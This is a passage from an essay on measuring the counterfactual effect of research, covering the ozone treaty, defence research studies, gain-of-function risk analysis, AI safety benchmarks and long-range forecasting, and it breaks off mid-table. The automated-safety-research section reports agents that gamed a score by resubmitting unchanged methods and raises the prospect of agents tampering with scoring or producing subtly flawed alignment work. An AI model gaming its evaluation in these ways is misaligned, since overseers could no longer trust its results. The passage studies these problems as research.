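A bigger problem is that the simulation assumes governments do nothing for decades while sunlight becomes more and more harmful. Governments would probably have acted at some point, and the United States had already banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, nine years before the treaty. The simulation therefore shows the effect of regulating CFCs compared with never regulating them. To isolate the effect of the Montreal Protocol, we would have to know how much countries would have done without it, or how much later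 they would have agreed on something similar. Even people close to the work found this hard to predict. NASA Earth Observatory quotes Richard Stolarski, one of Newman's co-authors, as saying he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did.

The treaty's effect is still much easier to estimate than the 1974 paper's. The treaty restricts emissions, which are the model's input. The paper could affect emissions only by influencing other scientists, who in turn influenced the officials who negotiated the treaty and the companies that developed substitutes. An atmospheric model doesn't include those people's decisions, so simulating the world without Molina and Rowland would require a judgement about who else would have made the discovery, and when.

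### Weapons and the choice of time window

In the 1960s, two American studies tried to trace technologies back to the research behind them. The Department of Defense wanted to know what it had gained from the research it had paid for since the Second World War. In Project Hindsight, teams of scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris nuclear missiles. They compared each system with its predecessor, identified the advances that made the new one better, and traced each advance to a research "event", a piece of work with a definite time, place and result.

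Chalmers Sherwin and Raymond Isenson reported the results in the journal *Science* in 1967. Of about 700 events, 91% were technology and 9% were science. Nearly all the science was done to meet a defence need, and research with no practical aim made up only 0.3% of all events. The obvious lesson for a defence ministry was to fund research with a practical aim and leave curiosity-driven research to others.

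The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, commissioned its own study, "Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science" (TRACES). A team at the Illinois Institute of Technology's research institute published it in 1968. The team selected five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the videotape recorder, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and a technique for trapping reactive molecules in frozen gas. Of about 340 events behind them, the team classed 70% as "non-mission" research (done for the sake of knowledge), 20% as research with a practical mission, and 10% as development.

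Much of the disagreement comes from how far back the two studies went. Hindsight mostly stopped about twenty years before each weapon, while TRACES went back fifty years or more. In the TRACES histories, non-mission research was most frequent between twenty and thirty years before an innovation, so a twenty-year window would have missed its peak. About 90% of that research was finished by ten years before the innovation.

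How far back someone looks can greatly change the result. Suppose an innovation involves 100 events. As in TRACES, 70 are non-mission research, and only seven of those occur in the last ten years. Of the other 30 events, 25 occur in those ten years, since development comes late. Someone who looks back fifty years will conclude that non-mission research supplied 70% of the events. Someone who looks back ten years will put its share at seven out of 32, or 22%, even if the two agree about every event they both examine.

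Sherwin and Isenson acknowledged that undirected science had been immensely valuable over fifty years or more, since there would be no nuclear or electrical industry without it. Their percentages measure only how recent research had improved weapons, but it's easy to quote the 0.3% without mentioning that it covers only twenty years.

The window can't explain the whole gap, because even the ten-year count in the example gives basic research far more than 0.3%. The studies also covered different inventions and sorted their events into different categories. A 2019 comparison in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine treats how to classify the development of a new material or the demonstration of a new concept under the TRACES scheme as a matter of interpretation. If one team called such work research and the other called it technology, their percentages would differ even for the same list of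 events. Each sponsor also got the answer that best justified its own budget. That doesn't prove that either team cheated, but both made many choices through which a preference could have affected the result.

Both teams also counted every event equally. According to the magazine, one of the few basic-science events in Hindsight was the creation of the transistor, without which most of the electronics in later weapons would not exist. It counted as one of 700 events, the same as a minor improvement to a single component.

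For a funder, the most serious flaw is that both studies started from successes and worked backwards. If 50 basic projects and 50 applied projects each contributed one event to a successful weapon, the count would be tied. But if there had been 5,000 basic projects and only 500 applied ones in total, an applied project would have been ten times as likely to contribute. Finding that rate requires starting with a list of grants, including those that led nowhere, and following them forward. Neither study assessed whether the inventions were good for the world. Hindsight could show that a piece of research had improved the Minuteman missile, but it didn't examine whether a better missile makes nuclear war less likely.

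### Findings that would have come anyway

A step can be essential to an invention even if the people who took it were replaceable. If a second laboratory was six months from the same result, the first one brought the invention forward by six months. This replaceability often reduces the credit for a discovery by far more than any dispute over each contributor's share.

As with the sewage monitor, the effect is roughly the reduction in the yearly hazard multiplied by the years gained. Nobody knows exactly how many years a discovery gained, so the calculation should use an average over the possibilities. If there is a 50% chance that a rival would have needed two years and a 50% chance that nobody would have succeeded for thirty, the expected gain is 16 years. A project can therefore be valuable even if someone else would probably have done it soon, because most of its value may come from the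 less likely case in which nobody would have.

Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone were already studying how chlorine destroys ozone in the stratosphere when Molina and Rowland identified CFCs as a major source of it, so another team might have made the connection within a few years. But a few years can matter a lot when a harm accumulates. If CFC production grows by 3% a year, it will be a third larger after a ten-year delay in limiting it, and the gas already released stays in the atmosphere for decades. A fair estimate of the effect of Molina and Rowland's paper would multiply the years it gained by the damage that each extra year of delay would have caused. Atmospheric models can estimate the damage, but the number of years remains a matter of judgement.

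For asteroids, researchers can even estimate how replaceable earlier work is. Grav and Mainzer expect NEO Surveyor to detect about 77% of the asteroids already in the catalogue. For those, the older surveys will have provided knowledge earlier than the new telescope would have. The catalogued asteroids it misses will contribute about 9% to the final completeness after its five-year mission, and the telescope can't replace this part of the catalogue in that time. Researchers can make this estimate because they know the telescope's design and can simulate what it will detect. Nobody can simulate in the same way whether another group of chemists would have had an idea.

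Credit is also hard to divide when several contributions are all necessary. Suppose the ozone treaty would have failed without the discovery of the chemistry, without the measurements over Antarctica, or without industrial substitutes for CFCs. Removing any one of these would remove the whole benefit, so each has a counterfactual effect of 100%, and the three add up to 300%. A funder deciding whether to pay for the last missing piece can correctly count the whole benefit, because all of it depends on that decision. But if three funders each claim the full benefit, adding up their claims counts the same benefit three times.

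Economists often divide joint credit by the Shapley value, which is the average of what each contributor adds across every order in which they could have joined. In this example, each contribution gets a third. This is reasonable for sharing credit after the fact, but a funder using it to decide whether to fund the last missing piece would value that piece at only a third of what it adds. TRACES and Hindsight counted events instead, so their percentages measure neither the counterfactual effect of research nor a fair share of the benefit.

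### Research that enhances pathogens

For asteroids, ozone and weapons, there was little doubt whether research had raised or lowered the quantity being measured. The direction is less clear for research on dangerous pathogens. Some researchers alter viruses or bacteria in ways that can make them spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new hosts, in order to learn which natural strains to watch for and how to prepare vaccines. This work, often called gain-of-function research, could help prevent a pandemic, but it could also cause one through an accident or theft.

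In October 2014 the US government paused federal funding for gain-of-function research on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS. The National Institutes of Health then hired a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, Meyer and Berger, 2015), a presentation to the government's biosecurity advisory board (NSABB), describes the firm's plan to assess laboratory accidents quantitatively, deliberate misuse semi-quantitatively, and the benefits separately. The institutes also commissioned a separate ethical analysis (NSABB, 2016).

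The government had asked for the absolute risk of an accident, such as one in 10,000 per laboratory per year, but Gryphon could give only relative risks, such as how much more dangerous one kind of experiment was than another. In *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*, Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) attribute this to a lack of data on human error in biological laboratories. Their analysis identified human error as the dominant source of risk, because most plausible accidents start with a mistake and a bad response can make them much worse. In one set of scenarios, they estimated that a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. Yet they found only one source of error rates from biological laboratories, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. For most errors they had to borrow rates from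 other industries, mainly nuclear power and aerospace.

The United States had no comprehensive system for recording laboratory accidents or near misses, and did not know how many high-containment laboratories it had. Ritterson and Casagrande contrast this with aviation, where regulators set up a no-fault reporting system after a 1974 crash that killed 92 people. Another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks earlier, but its warning had not reached the rest of the industry. Airline accident rates have since fallen to about a third of what they were in the early 1970s, although Ritterson and Casagrande claim only a correlation. They suggest spending $5 million a year on similar research for laboratories, or about 0.1% of the government's infectious disease institute's budget.

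Relative risks were still useful for ranking experiments in the same laboratory, because the unknown rate of staff error largely cancels out. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function studies carried enough risk to need additional oversight, a conclusion that a ranking can support.

A ranking cannot show whether an experiment does more good than harm. In an invented example, an experiment's results would lower a 2% yearly chance of a natural pandemic by a thousandth of its value for ten years, a total reduction of one chance in 5,000. The experiment is also five times as likely to start a pandemic as similar work with an ordinary strain. If the risk from the ordinary work is one in 100,000, the experiment adds one chance in 20,000 and lowers the overall risk. If the risk from the ordinary work is one in 10,000, the experiment adds one chance in 2,000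 and does more harm than good. The relative risk is the same in both cases, so the outcome depends on the absolute risk, which Gryphon could not provide. The published estimates for influenza experiments that Beard and colleagues compared disagree far too widely to settle the question.

The benefits were at least as hard to quantify. Gryphon described them mostly in words, as contributions to vaccines, treatments and surveillance, so nobody could subtract the risks from them. The benefits also depend on whether other research could replace the work. A result from an enhanced virus may help improve a vaccine, but its effect is small if safer experiments would have led to the same improvement a year later. The risk calculation has a similar gap, since banning an experiment in one country prevents less harm if a laboratory elsewhere carries it out.

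Outside experts had little chance to check the work before the advisory board discussed it. Klotz (2015), in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*, complained that he had less than a month to comment on a thousand pages and had to limit himself to the chapter on accidents. Ritterson and Casagrande conceded that the lack of absolute numbers had left open how much risk was acceptable and had distracted from the policy debate. They and others urged the advisory board to recommend a national database of accidents and near misses. The board did so, but the White House guidance of January 2017 did not include the recommendation.

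The government ended the funding pause in December 2017 and introduced case-by-case review of the riskiest proposals. A broader policy followed in 2024. In May 2025 an executive order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous research, and in July 2026 the government announced what NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls the first explicit prohibition. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research*, the rules can now cover any biological agent if the research could have sufficiently harmful results, whereas they previously applied mainly to a list of named pathogens.

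The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding "dangerous gain-of-function" research. If a project might fall into that category, the researchers and their institution must write a full risk-benefit assessment, which an independent body then reviews. Agencies have 180 days from 20 July 2026 to issue detailed guidance, and the 2025 suspension stays in force until they have issued it and the review system exists. For the most dangerous work, the policy relies on a general judgement that the benefits do not outweigh the risks. For borderline projects, it requires universities to produce the kind of assessment that Gryphon could complete only in relative terms, in a thousand-page report written under a government contract.

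Scientists remain divided over the new U.S. rules and gain-of-function research. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some who want tighter regulation fear that the rules' vague wording will make it less clear which studies are allowed. The American Society for Microbiology said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect and treat disease. In August 2026, Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff defended gain-of-function research in the *Baltimore Sun* as necessary for fighting future pandemics. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson replied in *Headwinds and harm* that they had confused ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and challenged them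 to name one diagnostic, drug or vaccine that the dangerous kind had helped develop.

His challenge is fair. To answer it, defenders of the research would have to give a good example and also show that safer methods could not have produced the same result in time. Critics need an estimate of how often accidents happen, and a convincing estimate would require the records that Ritterson and Casagrande asked for in 2017.

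## Whether AI safety research can be shown to make AI safer

Research on AI safety, like research on pathogens, may raise the risk it aims to lower. A method that makes an AI system more dependable often makes it more useful too. Customers then pay more for the system, and the developer can use the extra income to build a stronger one sooner. If stronger systems are the main danger, the method could hasten a catastrophe. It is therefore unclear from the start whether safety research raises or lowers the risk.

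Safety research can also raise the risk by making a developer more willing to release a system. Suppose a developer releases a system only if it estimates the chance of disaster at below 5%. It estimates 8% for its newest system, so it keeps the system switched off. Safety research then halves the chance to 4%, and the developer releases the system. The system is safer, but the chance of a disaster has risen from zero to 4%. If the developer had planned to release the system anyway, the same research would have cut the chance from 8% to 4%.

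In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that a project belongs to the field of AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Their definition, like the Future of Life Institute's, depends on a project's aims, so a project can meet it and still raise the risk.

### The balance between safety and capability

*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) proposes a test that judges AI safety research by its results. The test applies Bostrom's idea of differential technological development to individual papers. A more capable AI model can avoid accidents more easily, but it can also do more damage if someone misuses it or it pursues a harmful goal. The paper therefore treats greater capability as having a mixed effect on safety. When safety work increases capability as a side effect, the paper calls the increase a "capabilities externality".

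Researchers first measure how much their method improves a safety score, then how much it improves general capability, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The method counts as progress in safety only if it improves the balance between the two. More cautious researchers can look for methods that barely affect capability.

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, which means recognizing inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Models that are better at classifying ordinary photographs are generally also better at detecting anomalies. A team could therefore raise its anomaly detection score just by building a better classifier, but the model would be no safer than other classifiers of the same accuracy. Some methods pass the test because they improve detection without a matching rise in accuracy.

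Some researchers argue that they need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems don't require this, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities anyway. They also consider the worry that safety work creates a false sense of security and leads companies to release models earlier. They answer that many companies had no credible safety effort in 2022, though people should watch for the problem later. That answer gets weaker as companies do more safety work.

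The test also misses indirect benefits. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves think it is simplistic to demand that all work reduce risks directly, because accidents also depend partly on safety culture and competitive pressure. A paper that persuades engineers to test their systems earlier could prevent a disaster without changing any model's score.

### Safetywashing

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which Hendrycks and Mazeika co-wrote, examined the scores used to measure AI safety. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If a safety benchmark mostly measures general capability, a company can raise its score by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress in safety, a practice the paper calls "safetywashing".

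Ren and colleagues first built a single score for capability. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of the benchmark scores that varied most between models. This sum, which they used as the capability score, captured 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results.

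For each safety benchmark, they ranked the models by safety and by capability and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 100% if the rankings are identical, about zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. In the table, a higher safety score always means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
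|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text gives no answer | −37.3% |
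| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks in the table correlated with capability as strongly as capability benchmarks do with each other. The way a benchmark calculates its score can matter as much as its subject. Ren and colleagues measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, in two ways. The Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, because it rewards correct answers as well as good calibration. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20.1%.

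A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be valid, since stronger models may really repeat fewer misconceptions. But developers already have commercial reasons to build stronger models, so the problem is likely to shrink without safety research, which reduces the counterfactual effect of working on it. Sycophancy got worse as capability rose in these models, which made it a better target. A low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because one that scored models at random would also have a correlation near zero.

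### What later studies of benchmarks found

The models in the 2024 study are now old, and researchers have since asked the more basic question of whether safety benchmarks measure any consistent property. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety, and sorted the safety benchmarks into seven concepts, such as bias and refusal. Two good tests of the same concept should rank models in a similar order, but the correlations within a safety concept were often weak. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others in the same format than with others on the same subject.

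Accuracy on BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias tests. Yet it is often the only bias result that developers publish with a new commercial model. Desai and colleagues point out that weak agreement between bias tests may mean that a word like "bias" covers several different things, and that each test may validly measure one of them. Even so, a method that improves one bias score may not improve the others.

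*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines four benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that use tools and act over several steps. In one of them, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on R-Judge's main measure. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower, even though all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

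Another of the four, AgentHarm, scores how much of a harmful task an agent completes. Wang and colleagues compared 18 models across three benchmarks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best safety score on AgentHarm but was the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. An agent that attempts a harmful task and fails gets the same AgentHarm score as one that refuses. If a developer made such an agent more competent, its safety score would fall even if it refused just as often.

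Wang and colleagues also found that small samples of models can give misleading correlations. Across seven models, the AgentHarm score correlated at −0.64 with recognising harmless records, which suggested a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. The correlation between recognising harmless records and general knowledge fell from 0.85 with the first nine models to 0.16 with 20. The correlations that Ren and colleagues found across 26 models might also change with a different selection of models.

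A safety benchmark score also may not predict what a model will do in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a 2026 review of about 210 safety benchmarks, found that 68% of them test isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, unlike the way people use AI in settings where safety matters. Only 38% base their definitions or measures on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard. Combining benchmarks doesn't fix this. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) notes that people commonly treat the average of the five benchmarks in the HELM Safety collection as a measure of a model's safety, although nobody can assume that any of the five measures a single trait.

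Benchmarks can still be useful for judging research. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, points out that a benchmark can be good at detecting the effect of a change even if it is a poor general label for a model. A research team usually compares the same model before and after applying its method, so the benchmark doesn't have to rank every model correctly, as long as it responds to the behaviour the team wants to change and not to something else.

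### What two points of safety are worth

Suppose that, across existing models, a safety score rises by one point for each point of capability. A new training method adds eight points of safety and six points of capability. Any model that gained six points of capability would be expected to gain six points of safety as well, so the method has two points of its own:

8 − (1 × 6) = 2

The answer depends heavily on how much safety normally rises with capability. If it rises by half a point per capability point, the method's effect is five points. If it rises by 1.5 points, the method's effect is −1 point, so the model is less safe than others of the same capability. Researchers have to estimate this rate from a limited set of models, and the instability that Wang and colleagues found suggests that the estimate could easily be wrong by enough to change the sign of the effect.

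Even if the two-point gain is exact, we don't know how much it changes the probability of catastrophe. Two points on a test of stereotypes have very different implications from two points on a test of whether an agent resorts to blackmail. The starting score also matters, because going from 50 to 52 on a 100-point test removes 4% of the failures, while going from 98 to 100 removes all the failures that the test can detect. And the gain doesn't reduce risk if developers don't adopt the method.

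The subtraction also ignores any effect the six capability points have on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Suppose the first AI system powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe has a 10% chance of doing so, and that other safety research lowers this chance by 1.2 percentage points for every year before the system arrives. The new method lowers it by another 0.1 points. If the method's capability gains bring the system forward by one month, the loss of a month of other research cancels that benefit. If they bring it forward by two months, the method increases the risk overall. No benchmark can measure how far the method brings the system forward. Estimating this would require forecasting the method's effects on sales, investment and the pace of research, and comparing them with what would have happened without it.

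### The dispute over human feedback

The best-known example of this problem is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Safety researchers helped develop the method in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 drew enormous commercial interest to AI.

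Critics think that RLHF did more to speed up commercial AI than to make it safe. Raw language models were hard to use because they often continued the text instead of answering a question, and RLHF helped turn them into products. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave human feedback as an example of a safety goal with predictable side effects on capabilities, since users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can make models smarter. Figures from Ren and colleagues fit this criticism. Scores on MT-Bench, which tests people's preferences, closely followed capability and had a 79.8% correlation with the computing power used for training.

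Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed the method, argued in 2023 that his early work on it was net positive. In his view, the simplest plausible ways to make AI safe all involve people judging what a system does and training it on those judgements. He argued that researchers had to get the basic version working before they could study where it fails, for example when a system's actions are too complex for people to judge or when a system behaves well only until it can get away with misbehaving. More ambitious proposals, in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems, build on the same method.

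Christiano also thought the commercial effect was smaller than critics supposed. He argued that developers could have got much of the same benefit by training models to imitate good examples, and that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway as models improved and it became more valuable. He added that holding back a useful technique might only delay investment and lead to a more abrupt jump later. But he didn't claim all work on RLHF was good, and he warned against equating progress in RLHF with progress in safety.

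Christiano's point about replaceability applies to the benefits as well as the harms. If companies would have developed RLHF two years later without him, his work brought forward both the products and the follow-up safety research by two years. Whether the net effect was good depends on which mattered more during those years. The safety-capability test would have correctly flagged RLHF as a risk, but it can't account for the later research that RLHF made possible. Critics have a strong case that RLHF made AI more commercially attractive. It is much harder to show that it sped up the arrival of dangerous systems enough to outweigh what researchers learned from it. Neither side has a reliable estimate of how much sooner stronger systems will arrive as a result.

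### Automated safety research

A study from August 2026 shows how much researchers can measure when they choose specific behaviours in advance. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The study came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

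For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to improve a small openly available model. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored the trained model and shared the score with all five agents. The agents kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours. They weren't allowed to use the benchmarks' data or copy the behaviour of a stronger model.

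The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method had closed. With a benchmark that runs from 0 to 1:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to 1. Each behaviour had three to five benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven progress. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is 40%. If the score on even one benchmark doesn't improve, the combined result is zero.

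For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the behaviour in Petri, an auditing tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over, as one would expect if single benchmarks are as narrow as Desai and colleagues found.

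Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours. On all seven behaviours they addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, according to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

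The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores makes the winner look better than it is, and there were only about four human ideas per behaviour. The price difference is still large. At the study's rate of about $4 an hour per agent, five agents would cost $960 for the full 48 hours, not counting the graphics processors, while one researcher cost up to $1,200 for a day.

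The agents also cheated occasionally. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed, and in 26 of those cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods was included in the reported results. But Chen and colleagues note that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

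The study only partly applies the test that Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed. It rejected methods that clearly made a model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. This prevents an agent from making a model "safe" by making it useless, but it doesn't rule out methods that make the model more capable. A company that wants a safe product would welcome a capability gain, but a funder who worries about hastening stronger systems would want the study to have subtracted it.

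It is harder to say how well the ten behaviours stand in for catastrophic risk. They are relevant, since a powerful system that deceives people and seeks power is what many researchers fear most. But Chen and colleagues chose behaviours that other researchers had already defined and built tests for. They say their results may not apply to new or rare failures, or to failures that appear only when an agent works on something for days. The final title reflects this limit. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, made a broader claim and described the judge of success as "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human".

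Rare failures are a particular problem for benchmarks. By the rule of three, a model that passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure could still fail up to 0.3% of the time. At that rate, a million similar tasks a day would lead to 3,000 failures. For a failure that could cause a catastrophe, even one in a million might be too many, and ruling out a higher rate would take three million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use closely enough that the model behaves the same way in both.

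Some safety research has no agreed score to optimise. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that important parts of alignment research are hard to supervise, so automated researchers could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that isn't safe. Success on gradable problems is weak evidence about this danger, because grading makes errors on those problems easy to catch.

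Another experiment used a model closer to the systems that matter most. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% in a Petri audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full safety training. This suggests that a weaker model can help correct a stronger one, at least for known behaviours. But Sonnet 5 had optimised for the same type of audit, so the released model may be further ahead in other respects.

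### Whether measuring AI capabilities lowers the risk

Some organisations try to reduce the risk from AI by measuring how capable it is, without changing any system. The most prominent is METR, a non-profit research group. Its best-known result is a graph showing exponential growth in the "time horizons" of AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. METR's stated mission is to develop ways of assessing catastrophic risks from autonomous AI systems and to help people make good decisions about AI development.

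In 2026 a critic who had built one of METR's test tasks argued that METR's graph probably increases existential risk. Two partners at the venture capital firm Sequoia had cited METR's work in January as showing the one exponential trend worth betting on, and a journalist had used it as evidence that AI wasn't a financial bubble. If the graph encourages investors more than it alarms governments, it will speed up AI development. The critic also compared it to Moore's law, a prediction about computer chips that became a schedule because every chip company tried to keep up with it. On this view, evaluators should measure qualities they want to see more of, such as how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning, because companies that compete on such a score will make their systems safer.

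Defenders of METR's approach reply that nobody can judge whether a system is dangerous without knowing what it can do. If a developer claims that its model is safe because it can't carry out a long cyberattack alone, someone has to test that claim. METR used its time-horizon trend this way when it concluded that further development beyond OpenAI's GPT-5.1 would pose low risk from the threats it had studied, provided the trend continued for six months. Defenders also point out that METR first published its time-horizon graph in March 2025, after companies had released many of the models on it. The graph can't have caused that earlier progress, which came from more computing power and better training methods.

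That last reply doesn't answer the worry about investment since 2025. But AI companies and their investors have plenty of other evidence that AI is improving, including their own tests and rapidly growing sales, so the graph probably changes their decisions only a little. Governments have less access to such evidence and may learn more from METR. Both points make it more likely that the graph helps, but they are guesses about what people would have done without it. Researchers could partly test them by showing the graph to a random half of a group of investors and officials, then asking the whole group what they would fund or regulate. Survey answers would be weaker evidence than real decisions, but stronger than a handful of articles that mention the graph.

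## How well long-run effects can be predicted

A foundation choosing between the sewage monitor and the AI test can't wait fifty years to see which worked, so it needs causal forecasts, which predict the difference an action will make. One example is a forecast of how far the monitor would lower the chance of a pandemic killing 100 million people by 2050. A state forecast predicts what the world will be like at some date, such as whether that pandemic will have happened. Someone can correctly put the chance of the pandemic at 10% without knowing whether the monitor would cut it to 9% or leave it unchanged.

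The foundation could ask for two conditional forecasts, the chance of a pandemic if it funds the monitor and the chance if it doesn't, but the difference between them may not be the monitor's effect. Funders tend to pay for monitors when they are worried, so news of a large grant might reasonably raise a forecaster's estimate of the danger even if the monitor helps. Nobody can ever check the forecast for the option the foundation doesn't choose, either.

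Causal forecasts are not always harder than state forecasts. A Kenyan family's income in ten years is very hard to predict because it depends on harvests, prices and elections. But these affect families with and without a cash grant in much the same way, so they largely cancel out when the two groups' incomes are compared. If a researcher chose at random who got the grant, the comparison also measures the grant's effect, so the forecast can be scored. Even so, the economist David Rhys Bernard points out in *I will pay 30 superforecasters to make forecasts of long-run treatment effects*, a proposal on the funding site Manifund, that most research on forecasting has dealt with state forecasts.

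### The record of old forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, examined past forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead and concluded that we can learn very little from them. He was writing for Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which makes such forecasts about its own work.

Many past long-range forecasts were too vague to score. A 1972 prediction that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 can be checked (the true figure was about 370). But a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how accurate they must be to count as reliable. Another from the same year promised "wide access" to a central data store between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades depending on whether wide access means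 thousands, millions or billions of people. Some precise forecasts are also hard to check. Researchers commissioned by Muehlhauser tried to find out whether 400 cities had passed a million inhabitants by 2000, as someone had predicted in 1980, but their sources had figures only for other years.

The old forecasters rarely gave probabilities, which makes their accuracy hard to judge. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% confident in each, but a bad one if they were 90% confident. The difficulty of the questions also matters, since anyone can get a good record by making easy predictions, such as that the world's population will stay above five billion. To judge difficulty, we need a baseline such as an extrapolated trend or a poll of educated people from the same year, and most exercises had none. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected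 with even the best-known studies ever checked the results, so the forecasters had little reason to try hard.

He thought the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work came closest to avoiding these problems. However, most of the forecasts in Tetlock's best-known project covered only the next one to six months. An older project had included questions about the next 25 years, but in 2019 the answers were not yet known.

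### Nuclear powers and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2022) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power, and prove it with a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether particular borders would change or regions would secede. Some participants specialised in the subject, and the rest were well-educated generalists.

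The main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. Someone who always predicts no change gets an average score equal to the share of events that happened. The table also shows the score from giving that share as the probability for every question. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody in 1988 or 1997 could have known the share.

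| Question | Years ahead | Share that happened | Score for always predicting that share | Non-specialists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
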